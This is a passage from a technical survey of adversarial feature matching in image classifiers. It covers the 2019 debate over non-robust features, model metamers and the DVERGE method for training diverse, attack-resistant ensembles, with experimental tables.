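Euclidean distance compares both the size and direction of the features, while cosine distance compares only their direction and so treats (1, 2) and (10, 20) as identical. The right choice depends on what will use the features afterwards. Rozsa and colleagues always follow the gradient of the Euclidean distance, but when they attack a system that compares faces by cosine distance, they stop as soon as the cosine distance is small enough. Euclidean distance also gives most weight to the activations with the largest range. If one channel varies by 100 and another by 1, a run can reach a low ρ by matching only the first. Measuring the error in each channel separately reveals this problem. Dividing each channel by its typical spread fixes it, but dividing the whole loss by a constant does not.

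Rozsa and colleagues allow the target to be any vector of activations, and use the average over several photographs of a person. Inkawhich and colleagues use a single image. They pick a class at random and then take, from a small library of examples, the one whose features are farthest from the source's. *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) criticises single-image matching as sensitive to the choice of image and hard to scale to larger models and datasets, and *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports that the method had a low success rate on ImageNet. An unusual target produces a confusing failure, in which ρ is low but the network doesn't give the altered image the intended label. By the inequality given earlier, this can happen when the target image is close to a decision boundary, because its margin is then small and even a small remaining distance may be too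 much.

If the budget is too small, most pixels end up at the edge of their intervals and ρ stays high. When Yang and colleagues raised ε from 0.03 to 0.07 in a test on CIFAR-10, the average remaining distance fell from 1.056 to 0.703. Too large a budget produces visible noise. Sabour and colleagues saw little or no trace of the target in that noise when they used natural photographs, even at larger budgets. For some handwritten digits and small images, however, they had to raise the limit until the target was visible. This defeats the experiment's purpose, because an image that visibly contains the target should produce some of its features.

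Stopping after a fixed number of steps makes the amount of computation predictable but doesn't ensure a close match. Stopping when the distance falls below a threshold ensures the match is that close, but the number of steps is unpredictable. The threshold also has to suit the layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi observe that a distance of 0.1 is large where features lie close together, while a distance of 100,000 may be tiny where they are spread out. Sabour and colleagues judged the distance by comparing it with the distances between the target and its nearest neighbours of the same class. Rozsa and colleagues set their thresholds so that a face-recognition system would wrongly accept one stranger in a thousand. They counted a run as a failure after 500 steps because, in their experience, longer runs left highly visible changes.

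The algorithm also keeps two copies of the image, taking its steps on an unrounded copy and checking the distance on one rounded to whole grey levels. Without that check, a run may stop at a match that disappears when the image is saved.

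## What feature-matched images reveal about learned features

Close matches are possible even in untrained networks, so matched images are informative mainly when researchers use them for something else, such as training a new network or asking people what they see.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained networks on such images to find out why adversarial attacks work. In their terms, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a single number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

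$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the first of which is +1 or −1 and matches the label y 90% of the time. The second is always 0.05y. After scaling, the second pixel equals y, so its usefulness is 1, compared with 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the first. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can lower the first pixel's usefulness only to 0.7, but can change the second pixel from 0.05y to −0.05y, which lowers its usefulness from 1 to −1. Ordinary training favours the second pixel because it predicts the label perfectly. A network that relies only on that pixel classifies every clean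 image correctly, but this attack makes it misclassify all of them.

This sense of "feature" is broader than a layer's activations. Each activation is a feature after scaling, but so is the average brightness of an image, or a function that no network computes. Ilyas and colleagues treat the penultimate layer's activations as the features a network uses, because the network's scores are a linear function of them.

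### Training on images with matched features

Their feature-matching experiment tests whether a dataset can make an ordinarily trained network robust. For each target image in the CIFAR-10 training set, they chose another training image at random as the source. They altered the source until its penultimate-layer activations in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 came close to the target's, then gave the altered image the target's label. Because the source is random, what remains of it should not predict the label on average. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified photographs.

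The optimiser took 1,000 steps of L2 length 0.1, clipped each pixel to the valid range, and had no perturbation budget. The steps could add up to a length of 100, more than the 55.4 between the two most distant images possible in this format. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dogs and birds, it took 2,000 steps of length 1. The published procedure has no momentum. The momentum of 0.9 listed in the paper's settings applies to training the networks' weights.

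As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset by matching the activations of an ordinarily trained network. They also repeated both constructions starting from random noise, using 10,000 steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the CIFAR-10 test set, and its last two columns show robust accuracy under L2 attacks.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
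| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, on images matched to the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| The same, starting from noise | 84.10 | 48.27 | 29.40 |
| Ordinary, on images matched to the ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| The same, starting from noise | 45.60 | 1.50 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on images matched to the robust network produced a much more robust classifier, though one far less robust than adversarial training produces. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between the altered images and real photographs. At ε = 0.25, a network trained on the altered images had a robust accuracy of 62.49% on new images made the same way and 48.27% on the ordinary test set. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. The method still requires adversarial training, however,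 because it uses an adversarially trained network to make the images.

In the control, images matched to the ordinary network mostly look like their sources, so their labels seem wrong to a person. More surprisingly, a network trained on these images still classified 87.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results with networks of other designs, so the images did not merely encode the original network's weights.

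### Learning from wrong labels

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues ran a targeted label attack on an ordinary network instead of matching features, and labelled each altered image with the attack's target class. They again used PGD without momentum, taking 100 steps of length 0.1 under an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet.

The dataset had two versions. One used random target classes, and the other always used the next class in the list, so every photograph of a cat was labeled "deer". A new network trained on random targets reached 63.3% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set, and one trained on shifted labels reached 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

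Shifted labels are the stricter test because a network that learned from what a person sees in the pictures would consistently mislabel new images, calling cats deer, for example. The trained network gave 43.7% of test images their correct label and only 16.2% the shifted one. When Ilyas and colleagues instead built the dataset by attacking an adversarially trained network, 5.8% of test images got the correct label and 65.5% got the shifted one. The perturbations that fooled the ordinary network must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the labels of unmodified photographs.

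### The argument about transfer

Ilyas and colleagues used these results to explain why an attack built on one network fools another. Useful patterns are properties of the data, so networks trained separately on similar data are likely to learn many of the same ones, whatever their design. Some of these patterns are non-robust, meaning that a small perturbation can reverse them. If a perturbation reverses a pattern that two networks share, both make the same mistake.

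To test this, they trained five kinds of network on the shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50. The kinds that then scored highest on the original test set were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled most often. The same held for targeted attacks. This fits the argument, but with only five kinds of network, there might be a simpler explanation: designs that resemble ResNet-50 might score higher on both measures for reasons unrelated to patterns in the data.

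The argument also does not explain why momentum improves transfer. Gradients that point in similar directions from step to step might reflect shared patterns more than those that cancel out, but testing this would require building the relabelled datasets with and without momentum and comparing what new networks learn from them.

### The 2019 dispute

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, with replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the networks might have learned from faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the perturbation budget lets an attacker move it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but an attack towards each new label shifts it by 0.1 in the matching direction. This creates a small correlation that a network can learn from,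 even though the feature is robust.

To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten features from a robust linear model. On the random-target dataset, these features gave 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, which is a lower bound because more complex robust features might add to it. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leakage is a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests. On the shifted-label dataset, the same test gave 6.81%, below chance, because robust features there correlate strongly with the wrong label and a small perturbation can't reverse them. The leakage therefore weakens the random-target result as evidence, but not the shifted-label result.

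Another objection was that the definition of useful, non-robust features includes some whose predictive value comes entirely from a robust feature. For example, a robust feature could be added to a quantity that is always zero on real images but that an attacker can change a great deal. The sum predicts the label as well as before, but an attacker can now reverse it, so it counts as useful and non-robust. Goh described a mixture of this kind in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that the definition allows such features but pointed out that they cannot explain the shifted-label result. The attack would change only the added quantity, so the new network would associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail on real photographs.

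Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 for two epochs, until its test accuracy was 63.1%, and had it label the CIFAR-10 training set. A new network trained only on the 18,768 images the first network mislabelled, with those wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. In a more extreme case, a network that recognised handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing. A new network trained on the clothing, with labels such as "8" for a dress, classified 91.04% of digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the labels contain information about the network that produced them, so training on its errors partly copies it.

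Engstrom and colleagues replied that they meant this kind of copying, in which the new network learns the same features as the old one. They called it "feature distillation", the term that Yang and colleagues later used for feature matching. Engstrom and colleagues' reply accounts for why both kinds of mislabelled data can teach a network, but in it they also concede that successful learning from wrong labels does not by itself show that the information came from the perturbations. The evidence that it did is the reversal when the attacked network is robust, and the fact that the shifted labels contradict the visible content.

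### Attacks that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but almost no others. The attack lowers a combined loss on the attacked network f and ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀ of the same design:

$$J_f(x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} J_{f_i}(x', y)$$

Here t is the target class and y is the true class. The first term makes f give the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other networks giving the right one. Nakkiran tested the images on newly trained networks not used in the attack, and repeated the shifted-label experiment with the images. All attacks took ten steps, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 2.5. The table gives percentages.

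| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Correct labels after training | Shifted labels after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Some adversarial images thus exploit quirks of a single network, and new networks learn almost nothing about the correct classes from them. These images still contain useful patterns, because the second term in the loss strengthens whatever the ten networks use to recognise the original class. The dataset pairs those patterns with the shifted label, which may be part of why the new networks learned the shifted labels so well.

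Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile pattern. The task was to distinguish all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can solve the task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 noisy examples misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

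Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do and that fixing other faults will not remove those examples. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since new networks learned nothing useful from the perturbations that did not transfer. The two sides largely agree on these points. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction by calling attacks that do not directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

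The reply by Engstrom and colleagues is less secure where it argues that ordinary PGD does more than leak a few non-robust features. Their evidence is that networks trained on their shifted-label dataset prefer the correct labels to the shifted ones. Nakkiran's replication showed the same preference under the L2 budget, but under the L∞ budget the networks preferred the shifted labels, by 40.4% to 23.7%. How strongly networks prefer non-robust features evidently depends on the attack and the training setup.

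### Do other kinds of training find the same features?

If non-robust features belong to the data, one might expect networks to learn them whatever the training objective. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) with three methods that do not use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to different versions of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They trained networks on images matched to robust and ordinary supervised networks, then fitted a linear classifier to the trained networks' activations.

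The table gives results for Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes. Each figure is a method's accuracy divided by its accuracy when trained on the original images.

| Training images | Supervised | Contrastive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to a robust network | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.861 |
| Matched to an ordinary network | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training, and not truly useful. But they count a feature as useful only if it helps under every training method, whereas Ilyas and colleagues require only that it predict the label. Their experiment also puts non-robust features at a disadvantage. They kept the images matched to ordinary networks within an L2 distance of 0.5 from their sources, so nearly everything visible in those images is unrelated to their labels. Supervised training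 rewards a network for finding the faint pattern that predicts the label, but training without labels doesn't, so the network mostly learns the visible content.

Their transfer experiment avoids this problem because it starts from ordinary photographs. Attacks transferred easily between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. This limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues, since two networks trained on the same data don't necessarily share weaknesses, and the training objective can matter more than the architecture. The separation is not complete, though. Attacking a contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network through its own training loss only lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on it from 78.51% to 70.31%, while pushing the image's internal features away from their original values lowered it to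 33.20%.

Li and colleagues also retested the robust dataset with AutoAttack. With an L2 budget of 0.5, a supervised network trained on it had a robust accuracy of 19.49%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had found with PGD. Leaving out random flips and crops during training reduced this to 8.24%, a larger drop than the one from switching to the stronger attack. Under an L∞ budget of 4/255, the robust accuracy was 12.37%. In a separate comparison of all four training methods at the same L∞ budget, the worst result was 0.23%. The robustness that Ilyas and colleagues found is therefore real under the type of budget they used, but modest, and it does not carry over well to other budgets or training methods.

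*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) adapts the definition of non-robust features to several classes, calling a feature non-robust if a small perturbation makes it correlate with a different class. It concludes that such features are common in medical images too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares which parts of the input different classifiers are sensitive to under attack. The similarity between two classifiers' sensitivities was near zero if either had ordinary training, but consistently positive if both were adversarially trained. Between adversarially trained classifiers, images made with plain PGD transferred about as well as those made with OPS, the strongest attack in the 2026 transfer benchmark.

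This is hard to explain if transfer comes mainly from non-robust features, because adversarial training is supposed to suppress them. It is still consistent with the broader idea that networks with similar features share weaknesses. Adversarial training narrows the choice of features, so robust networks may rely on more of the same ones.

### Images reconstructed from robust networks

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, by the same six researchers as the 2019 paper, examines matched images directly. They altered one photograph, with no limit on the change, until its penultimate-layer activations matched another's. They used ResNet-50 networks trained on Restricted ImageNet and, again, projected gradient descent with no mention of momentum.

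Matching features in an ordinary network usually produced an image that still looked like the source, while matching them in a network trained to resist small L2 perturbations produced one that looked like the target, whichever photograph the optimiser started from. The details differed from the target's, but the main objects and shapes were recognisable. The robust network's reconstructions didn't need the smoothness penalty that Mahendran and Vedaldi had needed for theirs, and they worked even for pictures of classes absent from the training data. The difference between the networks also explains why images in the datasets described above resemble their targets when matched to the robust network and their sources when matched to the ordinary one.

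When the matching was repeated under a range of L2 limits, a small change to the image was enough to bring the ordinary network's activations close to the target's. For the robust network, the match stayed poor until the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training. A robust network is designed to resist small changes, but resistance to perturbations within the training budget does not fully explain why it needed such a large one. Even under tight limits, where the match was poor, some recognisable parts of the target appeared in the image.

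It is also easier to reconstruct images from a robust network's activations using a second network. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a simple generator to do this and got better reconstructions than from an ordinary network's activations.

### Model metamers

Judging reconstructions by eye is a weak test. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, replaced it with controlled experiments on people. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural image or sound does.

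An adversarial image changes a network's response but looks unchanged to a person. Metamers test the opposite case, where the network's response stays the same but a person's may change. Feather and colleagues started from random noise rather than a photograph, to avoid favouring any particular wrong class. They ran 24,000 steps of gradient descent, limiting each step to an L2 length of 1 at first and halving that limit every 3,000 steps. They do not report using momentum. When matching activations just after a ReLU, they treated its slope as 1 everywhere so that units stuck at zero could still receive a gradient.

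A metamer was kept only if its activations matched the original's better than the activations of randomly paired natural inputs matched each other, based on three measures and a million random pairs. The network also had to give the metamer the same class as the original. People then saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "clock", so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people recognised 88.8% of natural images, and the online participants did at least as well.

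The main visual experiment tested 22 people on metamers from five standard networks. Metamers from early layers closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them easily. Recognition fell layer by layer to near chance, although the networks still classified the metamers correctly. The pattern was the same for five networks trained on larger datasets, networks trained without labels, and networks trained to rely less on texture. The results were similar for two speech-recognition networks. Metamers from their late layers sounded like noise, and people choosing from 793 words could rarely identify the spoken word.

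Adversarial training made late-layer metamers easier to recognise in every visual network tested, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty to the matching also helped, but less than adversarial training. Even with adversarial training, people recognised late-layer metamers much less often than natural images. The reconstructions from robust networks therefore show an improvement over ordinary networks, but they do not show that robust networks process images as people do.

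More robust networks did not reliably produce metamers that people recognised better, either. Robustness and recognition had a correlation of 0.73 across 26 visual networks, but most of that came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, including against images built by feature matching from a source photograph, yet people recognised one version's metamers far more often. A network can therefore resist small changes that people ignore and still treat two images as identical when people see them as completely different.

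Other networks, like people, generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50. Across all the networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were mostly those that people recognised. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores some differences between images that people and other networks do not, and that adversarial training removes some of these quirks.

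This result can be reconciled with the claim that networks share non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues started from noise and optimised CIFAR-10 images to match an ordinary network's features, which makes the images close relatives of metamers. A new network trained on them reached 45.60% accuracy on real photographs. Recognising one unfamiliar image is a harder test than learning from 50,000 of them, because a pattern shared by many networks can be too weak to outweigh the network-specific noise in a single image and still be consistent enough across the training set for a new network to learn.

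If the noise is specific to one network, matching several networks at once should reduce it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) did this and obtained natural-looking metamers from late layers, whereas single-network metamers remained unrecognisable. It measured recognition by whether classifiers gave the metamer and the original the same label, so whether people would recognise these images as reliably remains to be tested.

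## Using distilled features to train diverse ensembles

Networks trained separately on the same data tend to share weaknesses, so averaging their outputs is a poor defence against transfer attacks, which are built on other networks. In tests by Yang and colleagues, such attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.03 reduced the accuracy of an ensemble of eight ordinary networks from 94.4% to zero. Their training method, DVERGE, uses feature distillation to expose each network's weaknesses and then trains the other networks not to share them.

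### Why members should fail on different images

Suppose an ensemble takes a majority vote and an attack fools each member on 20% of images. If the members always fail together, the ensemble also fails on 20%. If they fail independently, it fails on 10.4% with three members, 5.8% with five and 2.0% with nine. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the ensemble's failure rate falls exponentially with its size when failures are independent, and gives a similar bound for weakly correlated failures. An attacker who has every member's weights can undermine the independence assumption by searching for one perturbation that fools them all.

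Two methods from 2019, which Yang and colleagues use for comparison, try to reduce these shared failures. Adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP, comes from Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*. It lets all members agree on the correct class but makes them disagree about the wrong ones. For each member, ADP removes the correct class from the list of predicted probabilities and rescales the rest to length 1. With these lists as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

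$$\det(M^\top M)$$

Diversity is 0 if two members' lists of wrong-class probabilities are identical and 1 if all the lists are at right angles. If one member gives two wrong classes probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.02 and 0.08, their diversity is 0.78. When diversity is high, a perturbation that pushes one member towards a wrong class should be less likely to push another towards the same class.

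ADP also needs a term that rewards uncertainty in the ensemble's prediction. Pang and colleagues prove that without it, the best solution is for every member to assign all probability to the correct class, as in ordinary training. Because probabilities cannot be negative, two lists are at right angles only if the members never give probability to the same wrong class. With ten classes, eight members would have to divide nine wrong classes among themselves. A more important limitation is that the measure describes predictions on clean images and does not control how they change under attack.

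*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) describes the other method, which adds a gradient alignment loss (GAL) to penalise ensemble members whose input gradients point in similar directions. This is closer to how attacks work, but it compares gradients only at the training images, and an iterative attack moves away from those images.

### The diversity measure and the training loss

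DVERGE compares what fools each member. Write x′ⱼ for an image distilled from member fⱼ, using a source image x_s with label y_s and a target image x with label y. A person still sees the source, but fⱼ usually gives the image the target's label. Yang and colleagues define the diversity of two members as

$$d(f_i, f_j) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[J_i(x'_j, y) + J_j(x'_i, y)\right]$$

where Jᵢ is the cross-entropy loss of member fᵢ and the average runs over random sources, targets and layers. If fᵢ also gives x′ⱼ the target's label, its loss is small and the two members share a weakness. If fᵢ doesn't, its loss is large. The members can have different designs, because the measure only passes images between them.

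Training each member simply to lower its ordinary loss and raise its diversity could eventually diverge, because diversity has no upper limit. The cross-entropy for the target label grows by 4.6 each time fᵢ's probability for that label falls by a factor of 100, however small the probability already is. The ordinary loss can't fall below zero, so training could keep increasing diversity while accuracy gets worse.

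Yang and colleagues therefore train each member to give the distilled images their source labels:

$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{j \ne i} J_i(x'_j, y_s)$$

This loss cannot fall below zero, and lowering it still increases diversity. If fᵢ gives the source label a probability of 0.99, a different target label can have at most 0.01, so the loss for the target label is at least 4.6. In about a tenth of random CIFAR-10 pairs, the source and target have the same label. For these pairs, minimizing the new loss lowers the diversity measure but still trains fᵢ to predict the correct label.

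The final loss has no separate term for clean images. A distilled image is close to its source, so a member that learns to label one correctly should also learn to label the other. The loss also no longer includes the target's label, so the target image only supplies features.

The result resembles adversarial training, except that each member learns from attacks on the other members. A member can therefore keep a non-robust feature that no other member uses. Ordinary adversarial training would discourage that feature, so DVERGE should preserve more accuracy on clean images. Unlike the ensemble adversarial training described earlier, which uses attacks on fixed networks, DVERGE uses attacks on members that are still being trained.

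### The training loop

The procedure for N members is:

1. Train each member on clean images in the ordinary way.
2. At the start of each epoch, pick one layer at random.
3. Take a batch of target images and draw a random batch of source images.
4. For each member, distil the targets' features into the sources at the chosen layer.
5. Update each member once, using the images distilled from the other N − 1 members and the source labels.
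6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for all batches, then return to step 2.

Step 4 uses PGD with momentum, taking ten steps of ε/10. Yang and colleagues set ε to 0.07 for ensembles of three members and 0.05 for ensembles of five or eight, after searching for the values that gave the highest diversity and lowest transfer between members. These budgets are about 18 and 13 on the 0–255 scale, well above the usual 8 for attacks on CIFAR-10.

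DVERGE took 10.5 hours to train three ResNet-20 members for 200 epochs on one Titan Xp GPU. Adversarial training took 11.5 hours, GAL 7.5, ADP 2.0 and ordinary training 1.0. DVERGE is slightly faster than adversarial training because distillation only runs each network up to the chosen layer. Larger ensembles require disproportionately more computation because each member trains on the images from all the other members. One round of updates uses 6 batches of distilled images with three members and 56 with eight.

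### Results on CIFAR-10

The experiments use ensembles of ResNet-20 models and average the members' output probabilities. Yang and colleagues first attacked single members of three-member ensembles, using 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.03. With DVERGE, 3–6% of the images that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60–70% for ADP. With GAL, the rate between two of the three members was above 80%.

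They then attacked whole ensembles in three ways. The first was a transfer test, with images built on separate, ordinarily trained ensembles of three, five and eight networks. They used momentum PGD from three random starts, a version with random resizing and padding, and a version that gives more weight to gradients passing through ResNet's skip connections. With two loss functions, these attacks produced 30 altered versions of each test image, and an ensemble had to classify all of them correctly. The second was a harder transfer test, in which the attacker trained surrogate ensembles with the same defence as the target. The third was a white-box test using 50 steps of PGD with five random starts.

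The table gives accuracy in per cent for eight-member ensembles at an attack budget of 0.03.

| Training | Clean | Transfer | Transfer from copies of the defence | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| ADP | 93.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| GAL | 92.4 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| DVERGE | 91.1 | 65.0 | 32.0 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 79.4 | 74.9 | – | 48.9 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0 | 76.8 | – | 40.8 |

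DVERGE is much more robust than the other two diversity methods and loses only about three points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. But adversarial training is better against both transfer and white-box attacks. DVERGE has a clear advantage only for very small perturbations. With a budget of 0.01, DVERGE has 85.2% accuracy under transfer attacks and adversarial training has 78.2%, while at 0.02 the two are about equal. The main reason to prefer DVERGE at this point is its clean accuracy.

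Robust accuracy falls by half when the attacker trains copies of the defence. Separate runs of DVERGE therefore seem to produce ensembles with partly similar weaknesses, even though the members within each run differ. The training code is public, so an attacker needs only similar data to make a copy.

The low white-box accuracy is also unsurprising, because an L∞ budget limits each pixel separately. If two ensemble members depend on patterns in different pixels, the attacker can reverse both patterns at once. Giving the members different weaknesses therefore helps mainly when the attacker does not know them.

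ADP does better in the white-box test than under transfer, which should not happen if the white-box attack is working properly. Yang and colleagues suggest that ADP may mask its gradients, so even its 2.5% probably overstates its robustness.

### Combining DVERGE with adversarial training

To make members more robust individually, Yang and colleagues added an ordinary adversarial loss:

$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\sum_{j \ne i} J_i(x'_j, y_s) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J_i(x_s+\delta, y_s)\right]$$

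The second term uses ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. With λ = 1 and eight members, the combination is 5.6 points more accurate than adversarial training alone on clean inputs and slightly more accurate against transfer attacks at a budget of 0.03. In the white-box test, it is 1.4 points better at a budget of 0.01 but 8.1 points worse at 0.03. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the members' limited capacity, since learning diverse non-robust features leaves less of it for robust ones.

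The number of members also changes the balance between the two loss terms. With N members, the first term adds up N − 1 losses, while the second always has one. From three members to eight, clean accuracy rises from 81.4% to 85.0% and white-box accuracy at 0.03 falls from 44.1% to 40.8%. Dividing the first term by N − 1 would make ensembles of different sizes easier to compare. Lowering λ to 0.5 for eight members reduces clean accuracy and improves robustness to large perturbations.

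### The distillation budget

A larger budget ε brings the features closer to the target's and makes the images harder for other members to classify. Yang and colleagues distilled images from one ordinarily trained network and tested them on another. Raising ε from 0.03 to 0.07 increased the second network's loss for the source label from 1.726 to 4.738. The typical probability it gave the source label therefore fell from about 18% to 0.9%, leaving a much larger error for training to correct.

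The table shows how the budget affects the accuracy (in per cent) of finished ensembles. The transfer attacks use a budget of 0.03, and the white-box attacks use 0.01.

| Members | Transfer, trained at 0.03 | At 0.05 | At 0.07 | White-box, trained at 0.03 | At 0.05 | At 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 26.6 | 53.2 | 22.7 | 32.3 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 30.5 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 43.1 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
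| 8 | 42.8 | 63.6 | 71.3 | 51.9 | 57.9 | 52.4 |

At every distillation budget, adding members improves accuracy under both white-box and transfer attacks. The main results understate the improvement under transfer attacks because their three-member ensemble used a larger budget than the others. Raising the budget always helps against transfer attacks, but with five or eight members, raising it from 0.05 to 0.07 lowers white-box accuracy. It also lowers clean accuracy by about one to two points.

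In the five-member ensemble trained at the largest budget, 0.07, 79% of the images that fool the second member also fool the fourth, and 48% transfer in the other direction. Yang and colleagues do not explain the high transfer rates between these two members, though they suspect a connection with the drop in white-box accuracy. Their main five-member results use a budget of 0.05.

Transfer between members is a poor guide to how well the ensemble resists outside attacks. The five-member ensemble with the vulnerable pair is 9.3 points more accurate under outside transfer attacks than the one trained at 0.05. With three members, raising the budget from 0.03 to 0.07 only reduces transfer between members from 8–10% to 3–6%, but it raises accuracy under outside attacks from 4.2% to 53.2%. Besides separating the members' weaknesses, the larger budget trains each member on larger perturbations, which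 probably makes it more robust to other attacks. When tuning DVERGE, it is therefore better to measure outside transfer directly.

### The layer, pre-training and momentum

The next ablation compares random layers with a fixed layer in three-member ensembles. The table gives accuracy under the same two attacks as above.

| Layer used for distillation | Transfer | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| End of first residual block | 50.7 | 39.3 |
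| End of second residual block | 50.2 | 36.5 |
| End of third residual block | 32.8 | 31.0 |
| Output | 37.3 | 33.5 |
| Random | 51.0 | 37.4 |

Distilling features from deep layers makes attacks transfer least between ensemble members, but shallow layers make each member more robust on its own, a result that surprised Yang and colleagues. Choosing a layer at random gives some of both benefits. Its 0.3-point lead over the first block under transfer attacks is well within the standard error, which is about 1.6 points for 1,000 test images. The results support avoiding the deepest layers more clearly than they support choosing a layer at random.

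Pre-training on clean images helps but is not essential. DVERGE does slightly worse when trained from scratch but still outperforms ADP and GAL. Transfer of adversarial examples between members falls early in training, so Yang and colleagues suggest dropping the diversity loss in later epochs to save time.

The paper does not test DVERGE with momentum-free distillation, so momentum's contribution is unknown. One could measure it by training ensembles with μ = 0 and μ = 1 and comparing their accuracy under transfer attacks. Repeating the comparison at several values of ε would show whether a larger perturbation budget has the same effect as momentum.

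### Why gradient directions are not enough

*TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) revisits the idea behind GAL and examines when different gradients prevent transfer. If two networks have jagged decision boundaries, their gradients can be at right angles at almost every image even though the boundaries are very close. The paper therefore also requires the networks to be smooth. A network is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance the image moves.

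For a targeted attack with an L2 budget of ε, the paper proves that the probability of fooling both networks is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

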